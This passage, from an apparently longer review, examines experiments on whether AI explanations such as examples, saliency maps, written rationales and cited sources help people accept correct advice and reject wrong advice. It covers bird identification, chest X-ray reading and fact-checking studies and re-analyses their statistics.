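They illustrate this with two people who each complete two trials with correct advice. Person A makes one error at first and doesn't correct it, while person B makes one and does. RAIR is 1/2 whether it is averaged across people or pooled across trials. If B instead gets both trials wrong at first and corrects both, RAIR is still 0 for A and 1 for B, and the average is still 1/2. The pooled score rises to 2/3, even though each person is as willing to take good advice as before.

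Averaging the scores is also a problem, because someone who makes no errors on the trials with right advice has nothing to correct, which makes their RAIR 0/0. Casolin and colleagues scored such cases as 50%, which they took to be neither appropriate nor inappropriate reliance. But most groups' average RAIR was below 50% and every group's RSR was well above it, so these substitutions will tend to raise RAIR and lower RSR. They don't report how many scores they substituted. A person who can name 90% of the birds would get all seven right about half the time, so undefined scores could be common among the best participants. Leaving those people out of the average would have been safer.

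A person with only one relevant trial, whose score can only be 0 or 100%, also counts as much as a person with five. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a later experiment on advice from language models, avoids this by pooling the trials within each condition. Raees and Papangelis found RAIR in 10 of the 22 experiments they reviewed and RSR in 9, but scores with the same name are not always comparable.

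### Examples increased reliance on wrong advice

| Condition | First accuracy | Final accuracy | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Features | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Examples | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Combined | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

Every group improved after seeing the advice, and the group without explanations finished with the highest accuracy. RAIR and RSR both differed across the four conditions (p = 0.007 and p = 0.008). To find which conditions differed, Casolin and colleagues used Scheffé's method, which widens the confidence intervals so that researchers can choose their comparisons after seeing the data.

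The researchers mostly pooled the two groups that saw examples and compared them with the groups that didn't. RAIR was 0.3 to 32.9 percentage points higher with examples than with saliency maps (99% interval). This benefit was clear mainly against saliency maps, which had the lowest RAIR of all. RSR was 1.0 to 24.6 points lower with examples than with the prediction alone (95% interval). The researchers found no evidence that any explanation improved either kind of reliance over a bare prediction.

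Raees and Papangelis list example-based and feature-based explanations as having no effect on appropriate reliance. For example-based explanations, "no effect" could combine two opposite changes, a higher RAIR and a lower RSR.

Casolin and colleagues could not distinguish the combined condition from examples alone. They concluded that the combination was no more beneficial or harmful than its parts, which is a stronger claim than their data allow. Their test statistics imply groups of 65, 71, 70 and 68 people, and knowing these sizes makes it possible to apply Scheffé's method to single pairs of conditions.

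| Difference in RSR, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Examples below prediction-only: 9.5 | −4 to 23 |
| Combined below prediction-only: 16.1 | 2 to 30 |
| Combined below features: 11.0 | −2 to 24 |
| Combined below examples: 6.6 | −7 to 20 |

Of the two groups that saw examples, only the one that also saw marks did clearly worse than the prediction-only group. Its drop was close to the sum of the drops for each explanation alone. Adding marks to the examples might have made no difference, or it might have lowered RSR by as much as 20 points. The result is compatible with the authorship finding but supports it only weakly.

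The differences between explanation styles appeared only among participants who were initially at least as accurate as the AI, and the evidence for them was weak. Casolin and colleagues see a parallel in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), an earlier bird experiment with 136 participants, in which experts were more easily misled when the examples matched the AI's wrong answer.

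Saliency maps may have done badly because a coloured patch on a wing doesn't show what about the wing mattered. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, named the features instead. Their AI first detects features such as "striped chest" and then predicts the species from them. In an experiment with 342 people and two species of sparrow, accuracy was 79% with the AI's answer alone and 82% with the list of features, but the difference was not significant.

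Another group could also correct the list and watch the AI's answer change. They scored 83%, or 86% excluding the third who never tried it. The higher score is significantly better than that of people who saw only the AI's answer (p = 0.049), but it probably overstates the tool's benefit, because Bogani and colleagues removed less engaged people from only one of the two groups. Their parallel experiment on fraudulent emails was more encouraging. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the features but couldn't change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer.

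### Predicting the AI's answer

In a second part of their experiment, Casolin and colleagues tested whether explanations make the AI easier to understand, which is how they are supposed to help people. The same participants saw four new photographs with their usual type of explanation but without the AI's answer, and had to guess what the AI had answered. The AI was right on two of the four. Two had high-quality explanations, meaning that both example photographs showed the species the AI had chosen.

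When the AI was wrong and the explanation was good, people with examples guessed its answer correctly 33.6 percentage points more often than people with saliency maps alone (interval about 13 to 55). When the AI was right and the explanation was poor, they did 29.1 points worse. Each figure comes from a single photograph, so it may partly reflect that particular bird.

Understanding the AI better in this sense did not help people reject its mistakes. A participant can guess the AI's answer by matching the two example birds to the reference pictures, without learning why the AI chose that species or whether it was right. For this reason, Casolin and colleagues doubt that the test measures interpretability. In the main task, the screen already showed the AI's answer, so the examples could add only their resemblance to the bird.

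Similar images can also mislead people who have received no advice. *Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) asked 149 people whether photographs were about baseball, and whether an AI would classify them that way. Some participants also saw the four images that the AI treated as most similar, which the researchers had chosen so that they often belonged to the other category. In the last block of 20 photographs, these participants correctly predicted the AI's classification of 14.3 on average, compared with 12.8 for the others. But their own accuracy fell from about 99% to 93%, on a task that people without the extra images found almost trivial. The similar images seem to have changed what people thought the photographs showed.

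### When examples helped

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) found that examples did help people override wrong advice. Their 26 participants either judged from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 or guessed someone's profession from an online biography. They first answered 16 items alone, then answered the same items in a new order while thinking aloud, with the AI's answer and an explanation. The AI was right on ten of the 16.

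Half of the explanations showed the weight of each feature, as a bar chart for the census data and as coloured words in the biographies. The other half showed the two most similar cases from the training data. With examples, accuracy was about 71% on both tasks, compared with about 60% when people worked alone. With features, it was 61% on the income task and 64% on the biographies. When participants had been right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 24 of 38 cases with examples and 13 of 31 with features.

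Chen and colleagues used participants' comments to identify three ways people came to overrule the AI. Some had a strong hunch about the answer, like the participant who knew that truck drivers can earn a lot and ignored the AI. Some disagreed with the features behind the prediction, and others noticed signs that the AI was unreliable on that kind of case. Features often interfered with people's own hunches. The coloured biographies encouraged an approach that one participant described as "scan the pink, scan the blue" rather than reading the text.

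The biggest difference from the bird experiment is probably the labels on the examples. Chen and colleagues showed the AI's prediction for each similar case together with the true answer, so participants could see whether the AI had got it wrong. Almost all the advantage of examples came from cases where these labels revealed the AI's mistakes. In the published counts, the AI had misjudged both examples on 23 trials. Its advice on the item was also wrong on all 23, and participants ended with the right answer on 20 of them. On the other 55 trials with examples and wrong advice, participants were right on only 14 (25%), compared with 21% of the wrong-advice trials with features.

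Casolin and colleagues left labels out because saliency maps don't contain them. That made their comparison of styles fairer, but it also removed what was probably the most useful part of the examples. Chen and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why an earlier experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin found no advantage for examples. That experiment used only cases that the AI had classified correctly.

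The two experiments differed in other ways that could also matter. Thinking aloud makes people pay more attention, and most of Chen and colleagues' participants had worked with machine learning, so they may have known how to interpret an AI's errors on similar cases. People can also use everyday knowledge to read a biography, but few know much about birds. Chen and colleagues' experiment had only 26 participants and no prediction-only condition, so it can't show that labelled examples work better than a prediction alone.

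Some of these participants suggested highlighting the important words in the examples, which is close to what Casolin and colleagues did with birds. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, had more success with a different kind of mark. They used the same collection of bird photographs and asked about 60 people per condition whether the AI's answer was right, which it was half the time. In four conditions, the AI used one of two methods to choose examples by comparing parts of the birds. For each method, one group saw boxes linking five parts of the photograph to the matching parts of each example, and another saw the same kind of examples without boxes. The last two rows below give the results for the method with which people were most accurate. The figures for hidden boxes are calculated from the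 published rates of accuracy and rejection.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 90% | 41% |
| Examples similar overall | 96% | 33% |
| Examples with matching parts, boxes hidden | 93% | 39% |
| Examples with matching parts, boxes shown | 86% | 53% |

Examples chosen for their overall similarity made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, much as in the experiment by Casolin and colleagues. The boxes made people more sceptical, raising the rejection of wrong answers by 14 points and lowering the acceptance of right ones by 7, so people became better at telling the two apart. The boxes direct the viewer to compare one beak with another, whereas SHAP marks show which regions mattered in each picture separately. Combining features with examples can therefore have different effects depending on what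 the marks help people compare. The benefit may also be limited to unfamiliar material, because when Nguyen and colleagues ran the same experiment with everyday objects and animals, the boxes made no significant difference and people without an explanation were the most accurate.

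## Reading chest X-rays: text, saliency maps and both

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) found in *Fool Me Once?* that doctors and medical students reading chest X-rays accepted wrong AI advice more often with a rationale alone than with a rationale and a saliency map together. People did about as well with both explanations as with none, so the saliency map seems to have cancelled a harm that the rationale caused. The result therefore seems less opposed to the authorship and bird results than it first looks. Kayser's doctoral thesis, *Language as Interface to Medical Image Representation Learning* (2025), reports more of the numbers from this experiment.

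### The experiment

The 85 participants had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. About 39% were training to become radiologists, and the rest were medical students and other doctors. Nearly half had studied or worked mainly in Romania, and 29% in the UK. All had passed a quiz on three X-rays. Kayser and colleagues wanted people who knew enough to doubt the AI but would still pay attention to it.

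Each participant judged 80 X-rays in about an hour. Every X-ray came with a short note about the patient and one finding suggested by the AI, such as pneumonia. Participants rated the finding "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". They judged 20 cases in each of four conditions, in random order: prediction-only, saliency map, rationale and combined. To keep case difficulty equal across conditions, the researchers rotated the X-rays so that each one appeared equally often in every condition.

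To limit carry-over, the software presented the AI as four different systems, each with its own name and colour, although a single classifier made all the predictions. It was right on 14 of the 20 cases in every condition, which participants were not told. People in the pilot studies had agreed with the AI more and more as they got tired, so the researchers imposed three-minute breaks between conditions and doubled the payment for the best fifth of participants.

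Kayser chose a one-stage design so that participants would engage more with the AI. The experiment therefore measures overreliance in the broad sense.

Overreliance in this experiment means accepting false alarms, because the AI only suggested that findings were present, never that they were absent. The experiment therefore can't show how explanations affect doctors when an AI misses a disease. Answering "maybe present" also appears to count as agreeing with the AI. When participants reported a finding, they called it "definitely present" only about a third of the time, so much of the overreliance probably consisted of cautious "maybe present" answers.

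### How the AI explained itself

The rationales were single sentences that linked something visible on the X-ray to the suggested finding. The model that wrote them was trained on more than 38,000 such explanations, which Kayser, Emde and colleagues extracted from radiologists' reports for *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language* (2022). It received the AI's answer and then wrote a sentence to support it. It also reproduced the radiologists' hedging.

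The saliency maps came from Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal feature maps. Each feature map records where in the image a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM estimates how strongly each one affects the score for the suggested finding, then adds them together, weighted by those estimates. In this network the feature maps were grids of 7 by 7 cells, so the saliency maps probably show a general area better than the outline of a small abnormality. *XBench* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven newer models that connect images with text, and found that their heatmaps located large, well-defined abnormalities reasonably well but did much worse on small or diffuse ones.

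### Right advice with a bad explanation, and the reverse

An AI can give the right diagnosis with a wrong explanation, or describe an X-ray accurately and draw the wrong conclusion. Kayser and colleagues therefore had three radiologists judge the advice and the explanations separately. The radiologists decided by majority vote whether the advice was right. They then rated the correctness of the saliency map, the rationale and the two together, each from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the three scores.

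When the advice was right, the radiologists rated how correctly the explanation accounted for the finding. When the advice was wrong, they instead rated how correctly the explanation pointed to features that would be relevant if the suggested finding were present.

The researchers then divided the explanations of each type into a better and a worse half, which gave four kinds of case.

| Case | Advice | Explanation | Example |
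|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing | Wrong | Worse half | The AI suggests atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The rationale cites streaks at the bottom of the lungs. |
| Misleading | Wrong | Better half | The AI suggests bleeding into the air sacs. The rationale cites pale areas near the centre of both lungs and names bleeding last among four possible causes. |
| Confusing | Right | Worse half | The AI suggests aspiration, meaning that the patient has inhaled food or fluid. The rationale cites patches at the bottom of the lungs and mentions atelectasis before aspiration. |
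| Convincing | Right | Better half | The AI suggests pneumonia. The rationale cites a pale area in the lower right lung, which it attributes to "likely" atelectasis or possibly pneumonia. |

In the revealing example, participants were more accurate with the explanations than without, because the poor explanations exposed the error. In the misleading example, the explanations led participants to agree with the AI.

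Oddly, the rationale in the convincing example presents a different condition as more likely than the one the AI suggested. A rationale could evidently get a high score without firmly supporting the AI's answer.

"Better" is also relative. Explanations of wrong advice generally scored much lower than explanations of right advice, yet the published percentages imply that about half of them were classed as better. The researchers must have split the right-advice and wrong-advice cases separately. So a misleading explanation is one of the more accurate explanations of wrong advice, and might still be fairly poor.

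### The combination did no better than a bare prediction

The thesis gives the accuracy for each condition, estimated with a statistical model that adjusts for participants' skill and the difficulty of the X-rays.

| AI's advice | Prediction-only | Saliency map | Rationale | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 52.7% | 53.1% | 46.4% | 53.7% |
| Right | 73.8% | 71.4% | 74.5% | 72.3% |
| All cases | 67.0% | 65.4% | 65.5% | 66.3% |

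Across all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly. In each condition, participants scored below the 70% they would have reached by always agreeing with the AI.

When the AI's advice was wrong, accuracy was 7.3 percentage points lower with a rationale alone than with both explanations (p < 0.05). It was also significantly lower than with a saliency map alone. Kayser and colleagues report this second difference as 6.2 points, but the percentages in the thesis differ by 6.7 points.

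Kayser and colleagues write in their summary that the combination "alleviated" the overreliance caused by text. This fairly describes the difference between the two conditions that included a rationale, but there is almost no evidence that the combination protects people from wrong advice, as the wording could suggest. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was only one percentage point higher with both explanations than with a bare prediction. Each condition produced about 510 answers to wrong advice, and if they were independent, the 95% interval for that difference would run from about 5 points worse to 7 points better.

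The harm from the rationale is less certain than the paper's conclusion of "severe overreliance" suggests. When the AI's advice was wrong, accuracy was 6.3 points lower with a rationale than with a bare prediction, but this difference apparently reached only p < 0.1. The two significant differences were between the rationale and the other explanations, which happened to score slightly higher than the bare prediction.

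The ranking also depends on how often the AI is wrong. When its advice was right, people did 2.2 points better with the rationale alone than with the combination. This difference is doubtful, but if it were real, the rationale alone would give better results overall with any AI that was right more than about 77% of the time.

Some of the wrong answers may have been only slightly wrong. The researchers removed every case that one radiologist had marked "not present" and another "definitely present", but they kept cases where one said "not present" and another "maybe present". A participant who followed the AI's wrong advice as far as "maybe present" could therefore have agreed with one of the three radiologists. On the remaining cases, pairs of radiologists agreed moderately, with kappa scores from 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

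### Which results survive correction

Kayser and colleagues compared all six pairs of the four conditions across all cases, then separately for right and wrong advice, and then within each of the four kinds of case, for a total of 42 comparisons. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about two would look significant even if the explanations had no effect. They preregistered the study, so they couldn't choose their analysis after seeing the results, but preregistration doesn't reduce the risk of false positives from making 42 comparisons.

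They therefore also published results with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values and requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows, aiming to limit the share of reported effects that are false. After correction, only two differences still had p-values below 0.05. Both came from cases where the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the advice. In those cases, people did better with the combination than with a prediction alone or a rationale alone.

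The correction removed the most alarming result about rationales, the finding that in misleading cases people were 10.1 points less accurate with a rationale than with a prediction alone.

The corrected results don't include the main comparisons under wrong advice, but a rough calculation suggests that these would not have stayed significant either. If a difference of 6.3 points was not significant at the 0.05 level, its standard error was at least 3.2 points. With a similar standard error, a difference of 7.3 points has a p-value of at least 0.02. Correcting for just the six pairs under wrong advice would require a p-value below about 0.008. The experiment's best-known finding, that text alone leads to more overreliance than text with a saliency map, is therefore plausible but not firmly established.

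### When the explanation matched the advice

Kayser and colleagues call an explanation "insightful" when it is good and the advice is right, or when it is poor and the advice is wrong. They call other explanations "deceptive". With insightful explanations, accuracy was 76.5% when people saw both text and saliency maps, 6.3 points higher than with the prediction alone (p < 0.005). With deceptive explanations, accuracy was 60.0% when people saw both, 3.9 points lower than with the prediction alone (p = 0.06).

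| Case | Prediction-only | Saliency map | Rationale | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing | 54.4% | 59.4% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Misleading | 51.0% | 46.8% | 40.9% | 47.6% |
| Confusing | 70.2% | 64.7% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| Convincing | 77.3% | 78.2% | 78.7% | 82.5% |

When the AI's advice was wrong, combining text with saliency maps looked unremarkable overall because it helped by about 3 points when the explanations were poor and hurt by about 3 points when they were good.

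Part of the 6.3-point gain over a bare prediction could be due to easier X-rays, because the prediction-only and combined figures in each row don't come from exactly the same set of images. A bare prediction has no explanation to rate, so the researchers sorted those cases by the average rating of the three explanations that other participants saw.

The matched cases were easier. Without an explanation, people were right on 70.2% of them and 63.9% of the others, a gap of 6.3 points that explanation quality can't have caused. The gap was 16.5 points with the combination and 13.0 with saliency maps, but only 7.0 with rationales. This is good evidence that people responded to the quality of the saliency maps, and that they did not notice, or did not care, whether a rationale was accurate.

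Kayser concludes that saliency maps and rationales should be combined when explanation and advice match. A hospital can't follow that recommendation without knowing in advance which advice is wrong, but it can look for an AI with better explanations. If every explanation came from the better half, the figures above imply an overall accuracy of about 72% with the combination and 69% with a bare prediction. With only the worse half, accuracy would be about 2 points lower with the combination than with a bare prediction. On this evidence, better explanations would be worth having with an AI that is right 70% of the time, although they would also make its errors harder to catch.

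### Time and preferences

Participants took 36.0 seconds per case with a prediction alone, 39.6 with a saliency map, 42.8 with a rationale and 43.1 with both. Kayser finds it promising that adding a saliency map to a rationale took almost no extra time, but this may also mean that people only glanced at the map. They spent no longer on poor explanations than on good ones, which is a little surprising if they were checking the explanations.

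On average, participants ranked the rationale first, the combination second, the bare prediction third and the saliency map last, although slightly more people put the combination first (40.0%) than the rationale (38.9%). They guessed that the AI with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with rationales, although both used the same classifier. The three radiologists, by contrast, had generally scored the saliency maps higher for correctness than the rationales.

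Some participants complained that the two explanations contradicted each other. One described a saliency map and a comment pointing to opposite sides of the chest. The filter in the authorship experiment ruled out such conflicts. Kayser and colleagues didn't test whether people rejected wrong advice more often when the explanations disagreed.

### Later clinical studies

No later clinical study described here repeats the full comparison. The closest is Wagner and Schlippe's (2026) *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, which surveyed 33 physicians about written, visual and combined explanations. The physicians rated a written report with a box around the relevant part of the image as the easiest to understand, the most complete, the quickest to use and the most applicable. Half of the participants trusted false diagnoses, but that figure covers all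 the explanations together, so it's unclear whether the favourite format made false diagnoses more believable. This is a concern because Kayser and colleagues found that people preferred the explanation that served them worst.

Two other studies gave clinicians more than one kind of help without separating the effects. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), one group saw only the genetic syndrome an AI suggested from a photograph of a face, while another also saw a saliency map and scores for the importance of each facial region. Participants rated the two explanations similarly and used their names interchangeably, so they may have treated them as a single explanation. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 94 radiographers and students saw a heatmap first and then the AI's diagnosis with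 a confidence figure. The feedback generally improved accuracy when the AI was right but not when it was wrong. Because everyone saw the heatmap first, the study can't show what a heatmap would add to a diagnosis already on the screen.

There is more new evidence on text alone, and it is mixed. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment on skin disease, led by the department's Orson Xu, with nearly 800 laypeople and primary care physicians. Participants saw the AI's prediction alone or with similar images, a heat map or a written explanation, according to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) reports that when the AI was wrong, laypeople's accuracy fell by 21.1% with written explanations and 14.6% with the prediction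 alone. That resembles the pattern in the chest X-ray experiment.

The physicians in Xu's experiment were less swayed by wrong explanations. AI help improved their accuracy by 17.7% with written explanations and 25.8% with the prediction alone, but the difference was not significant. People relied on the AI more when they saw explanations before forming their own view, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. The chest X-ray experiment might therefore find less overreliance if participants judged each X-ray before seeing the AI's explanation.

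Text helped in another radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer et al., 2026), which randomly assigned physicians to groups of 23 to 30. Physicians who saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2% more accurate than those who saw its standard answer without an explanation (p = 0.040) and 9.7% more accurate than those who saw a list of possible diagnoses (p = 0.004). Step-by-step reasoning gives a physician several places to notice a mistake, whereas the rationales in the chest X-ray experiment were single sentences that often named several possible causes. The harm that Kayser and colleagues attribute to text may therefore be specific to short, hedged rationales.

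## Checking facts: explanations, sources and both

In the experiments on authorship, birds and X-rays, AI models produced or selected everything people saw alongside the answer. Fact-checking experiments often provide outside evidence, such as a Wikipedia passage, a news article or a link. The people who wrote it did not know what the AI would answer, so it can contradict the AI. Outside evidence has generally helped people reject wrong answers, but adding the AI's explanation seems to reduce that benefit.

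### Wikipedia passages and ChatGPT's explanations

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true or false. The claims were difficult because people had written them, using Wikipedia, to fool other people. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune, which has more than 13 moons.

Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true, in one of five conditions. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia. A third saw ChatGPT's explanation, which included a verdict on the claim. A fourth saw a "contrastive" explanation, in which ChatGPT argued on one side of the screen that the claim was true and on the other that it was false. The last group saw the passages together with the ordinary explanation, which cited them.

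GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, generated the explanations in the summer of 2023. Its verdicts were right 78% of the time when it was given the same ten passages, and 59.5% of the time without them.

People judged 59% of the claims correctly on their own, 73% with passages and 74% with an explanation. They took about 1.0 minute per claim with an explanation and 2.5 minutes with passages. Accuracy was similar with passages and explanations overall, but differed greatly when ChatGPT was wrong. The table divides the claims by whether ChatGPT's ordinary explanation reached the right verdict, and uses the same division for groups that never saw that explanation.

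| Shown with the claim | People's accuracy, ChatGPT right | People's accuracy, ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Contrastive explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the explanation was wrong, people's accuracy was 35%, below chance. Adding the passages raised it to 43%, still below the 54% of people who had only the passages. People given both weren't skipping the passages, since they took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than people without an explanation.

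Si and colleagues write in their introduction that contrastive explanations and the combination both significantly reduced overreliance. Their tests support this for contrastive explanations (p = 0.009) but not for the combination (p = 0.15). Each group had only 16 people, and the published averages and standard deviations are compatible with passages lowering accuracy by 6 points or raising it by 22 when the explanation was wrong. The drop from 54% to 43% could also be due to chance.

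The experiment had no prediction-only condition. People who saw only passages didn't know ChatGPT's verdict, so if people who saw both passages and explanations did do worse, the verdict alone might have misled them.

### Links beside an answer

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) did include a prediction-only condition and had far more participants. It began with a small study in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT-4o to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with the wrong answer in nine of those cases.

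Participants paid attention to how fully ChatGPT explained an answer, whether it contradicted itself and what its sources were. One had to calculate how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with every square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, which the participant realised only after checking the sources. The participants then repeated their questions with suggested follow-up prompts. Across both rounds, participants answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources.

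Kim and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with the help of an invented AI called Theta. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither, and everyone saw each combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

The researchers generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. The links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and led to real pages that were mostly accurate, so people who followed them had a good chance of discovering an error.

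| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Confidence when it was wrong (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 |

People agreed with bare answers more often when the answers were wrong because the researchers had deliberately picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. On these questions, the wrong answers were the ones that sounded plausible. Participants gave only one answer per question, so the third column measures overreliance in the broad sense, and only the differences between its rows show the effect of the explanations and sources.

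Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, and the effect of sources depended significantly on whether the answer was right (p = 0.002).

When people saw both an explanation and sources, they agreed with wrong answers about as often as when they saw the answer alone. Sources alone had reduced this agreement by 10 percentage points, and adding an explanation reversed nearly all of that reduction. As in the chest X-ray experiment, the explanatory text seems to do harm on its own, and a second kind of help offsets it.

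The effects of explanations and sources may simply add up. When the answer was wrong, an explanation raised agreement by 4.6 points without sources and by 8.7 points with them. That difference could be due to chance, and Kim and colleagues found no significant interaction between explanations and sources for agreement or accuracy.

Explanations and sources did interact in their effects on people's ratings of their own confidence and of the quality of the answers. Each raised these ratings, but the increase from both together was smaller than the sum of the separate increases. People were still most confident when they had both, including when they were wrong to trust the answer.

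Based on the figures in the table, people would do better with explanations and sources together than with sources alone if the AI were right more than about 57% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right more often than that on the difficult claims of 2023. The estimate is rough because, when the AI was right, the gain from adding an explanation to sources was barely distinguishable from chance.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and people opened one on only about a quarter of the occasions when they could. When Theta was wrong, people were right 37% of the time if they had opened a source, 24% if they had links but didn't open them, and 19.5% if they had no links. Careful people may be more likely both to open links and to get the answer right, so the gap between 37% and 24% may not be entirely due to what they read. The linked pages were mostly accurate, yet people who opened one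 still ended with the wrong answer nearly two thirds of the time in these cases.

### Contradictions inside an explanation

A contradiction within an explanation can also reveal an error. Three of the 12 explanations that ChatGPT wrote for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million.

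In Kim and colleagues' study, people agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, and 83.3% of the time when it did not (p = 0.002). Without an explanation they agreed about 73% of the time, so the contradictions seem to have cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect without making people much more sceptical than they were with no explanation. The contradictions occurred by chance in the answers to three questions, which may also have differed from the other nine in how tempting the wrong answer was.

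Participants in the earlier experiment by Si and colleagues noticed contradictions too. One true claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT labeled this false, but its explanation stated that Hughes died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Among people who saw only an explanation and correctly rejected it, contradictions like this were the most common reason, at 40.7%. Among people who also had the passages, contradictions made up only 15.9% of the reasons, while 63.5% came from the passages.

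Contradictions in explanations will probably protect readers only temporarily, because they depend on the AI making clumsy mistakes. A model that reasons more carefully could still start from a false claim and explain it consistently. Readers would then need something other than the explanation to find the error.

### People with an explanation opened less of the evidence

Few people in the Theta experiment checked the sources, perhaps partly because they had to leave the page to do so. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put two evidence documents inside the task, where participants could open them with a click. The 208 participants assessed eight claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated. An AI helped them by giving a verdict and a percentage for its certainty. Half of the verdicts were wrong. For example, the AI judged it true that all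 tea bags contain harmful microplastics.

One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a control group read only a sentence repeating the verdict and certainty. All but three people opened at least one document. In the control group, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. People apparently treated the explanation as a summary that saved them some reading.

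This did not clearly lead to more mistakes. *Show me the evidence* doesn't test overreliance separately. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints a later version of the study and does test it. People accepted 39.5% of wrong verdicts with an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty and 35.5% with neither. These differences were not significant (F(2, 205) = 1.186, p = 0.307).

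Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations do not necessarily cause overreliance when people have the evidence. They may be right, but the experiment is too small to rule out an important effect. The published averages and F value imply a 95% interval for the effect of the verdict explanation that runs from about 5 points less overreliance to 13 points more. That interval includes the 8.7-point increase that explanations caused when shown beside sources in the Theta experiment. Because every participant had the evidence, the study can't show how much it protected them.

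The task may have hidden some of the value of evidence. In early trials, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true, but participants concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI. To draw attention back to the AI, they added a time limit and instead asked whether participants would use its prediction or do more research. Someone who chose more research may have spotted an error or may only have felt unsure. Under the original task, the evidence might have made the AI's verdict, and any explanation of it, largely irrelevant.

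Some participants used the documents and the explanation together. One wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." An explanation that quotes the evidence gives readers a specific claim to check, which may partly make up for reading less.

### Evidence that can disagree with the AI

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared evidence with explanations and showed participants an AI answer in every condition. The 162 participants saw answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about threatened animals, and 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could search the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI's explanation without the article.

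Participants with the explanation accepted 86.5% of all answers, compared with 71.5% for those with the article and 64.7% for those with the paragraphs. Together with the published accuracy, these rates imply that participants accepted about 60% of the wrong answers with the explanation, about 26% with the article and about 19% with the paragraphs. The explanation group was also the fastest, at 25 seconds per answer, compared with 33 for the paragraphs group and 46 for the article group.

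The set-up probably exaggerates the danger of explanations. The instructions told participants that a different AI would check the answer and write the explanation, but the researchers had prompted this model to justify the answer, even when it was wrong. Some of its explanations disputed the answer anyway. Participants who trusted the instructions had good reason to believe the explanation, since it looked like an independent check.

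The paragraphs were effective because a search can only return text that is in the article, while a model asked to justify a wrong answer can invent support for it. For example, one wrong answer placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada, and no paragraph in the article said that. Irons and colleagues make a related distinction between automating the search for information and automating the decision. The paragraphs automated only the search and left the decision to people, whereas the explanation also recommended an answer.

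Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) varied these parts separately in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They asked people to fact-check sentences written by the company's Gemini model, and built an AI assistant that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a judgement. One group worked without help, and nine others saw different parts of the assistant's output. The main analysis covers 280 sentences on which the assistant was unsure and its judgement was right only 60.5% of the time.

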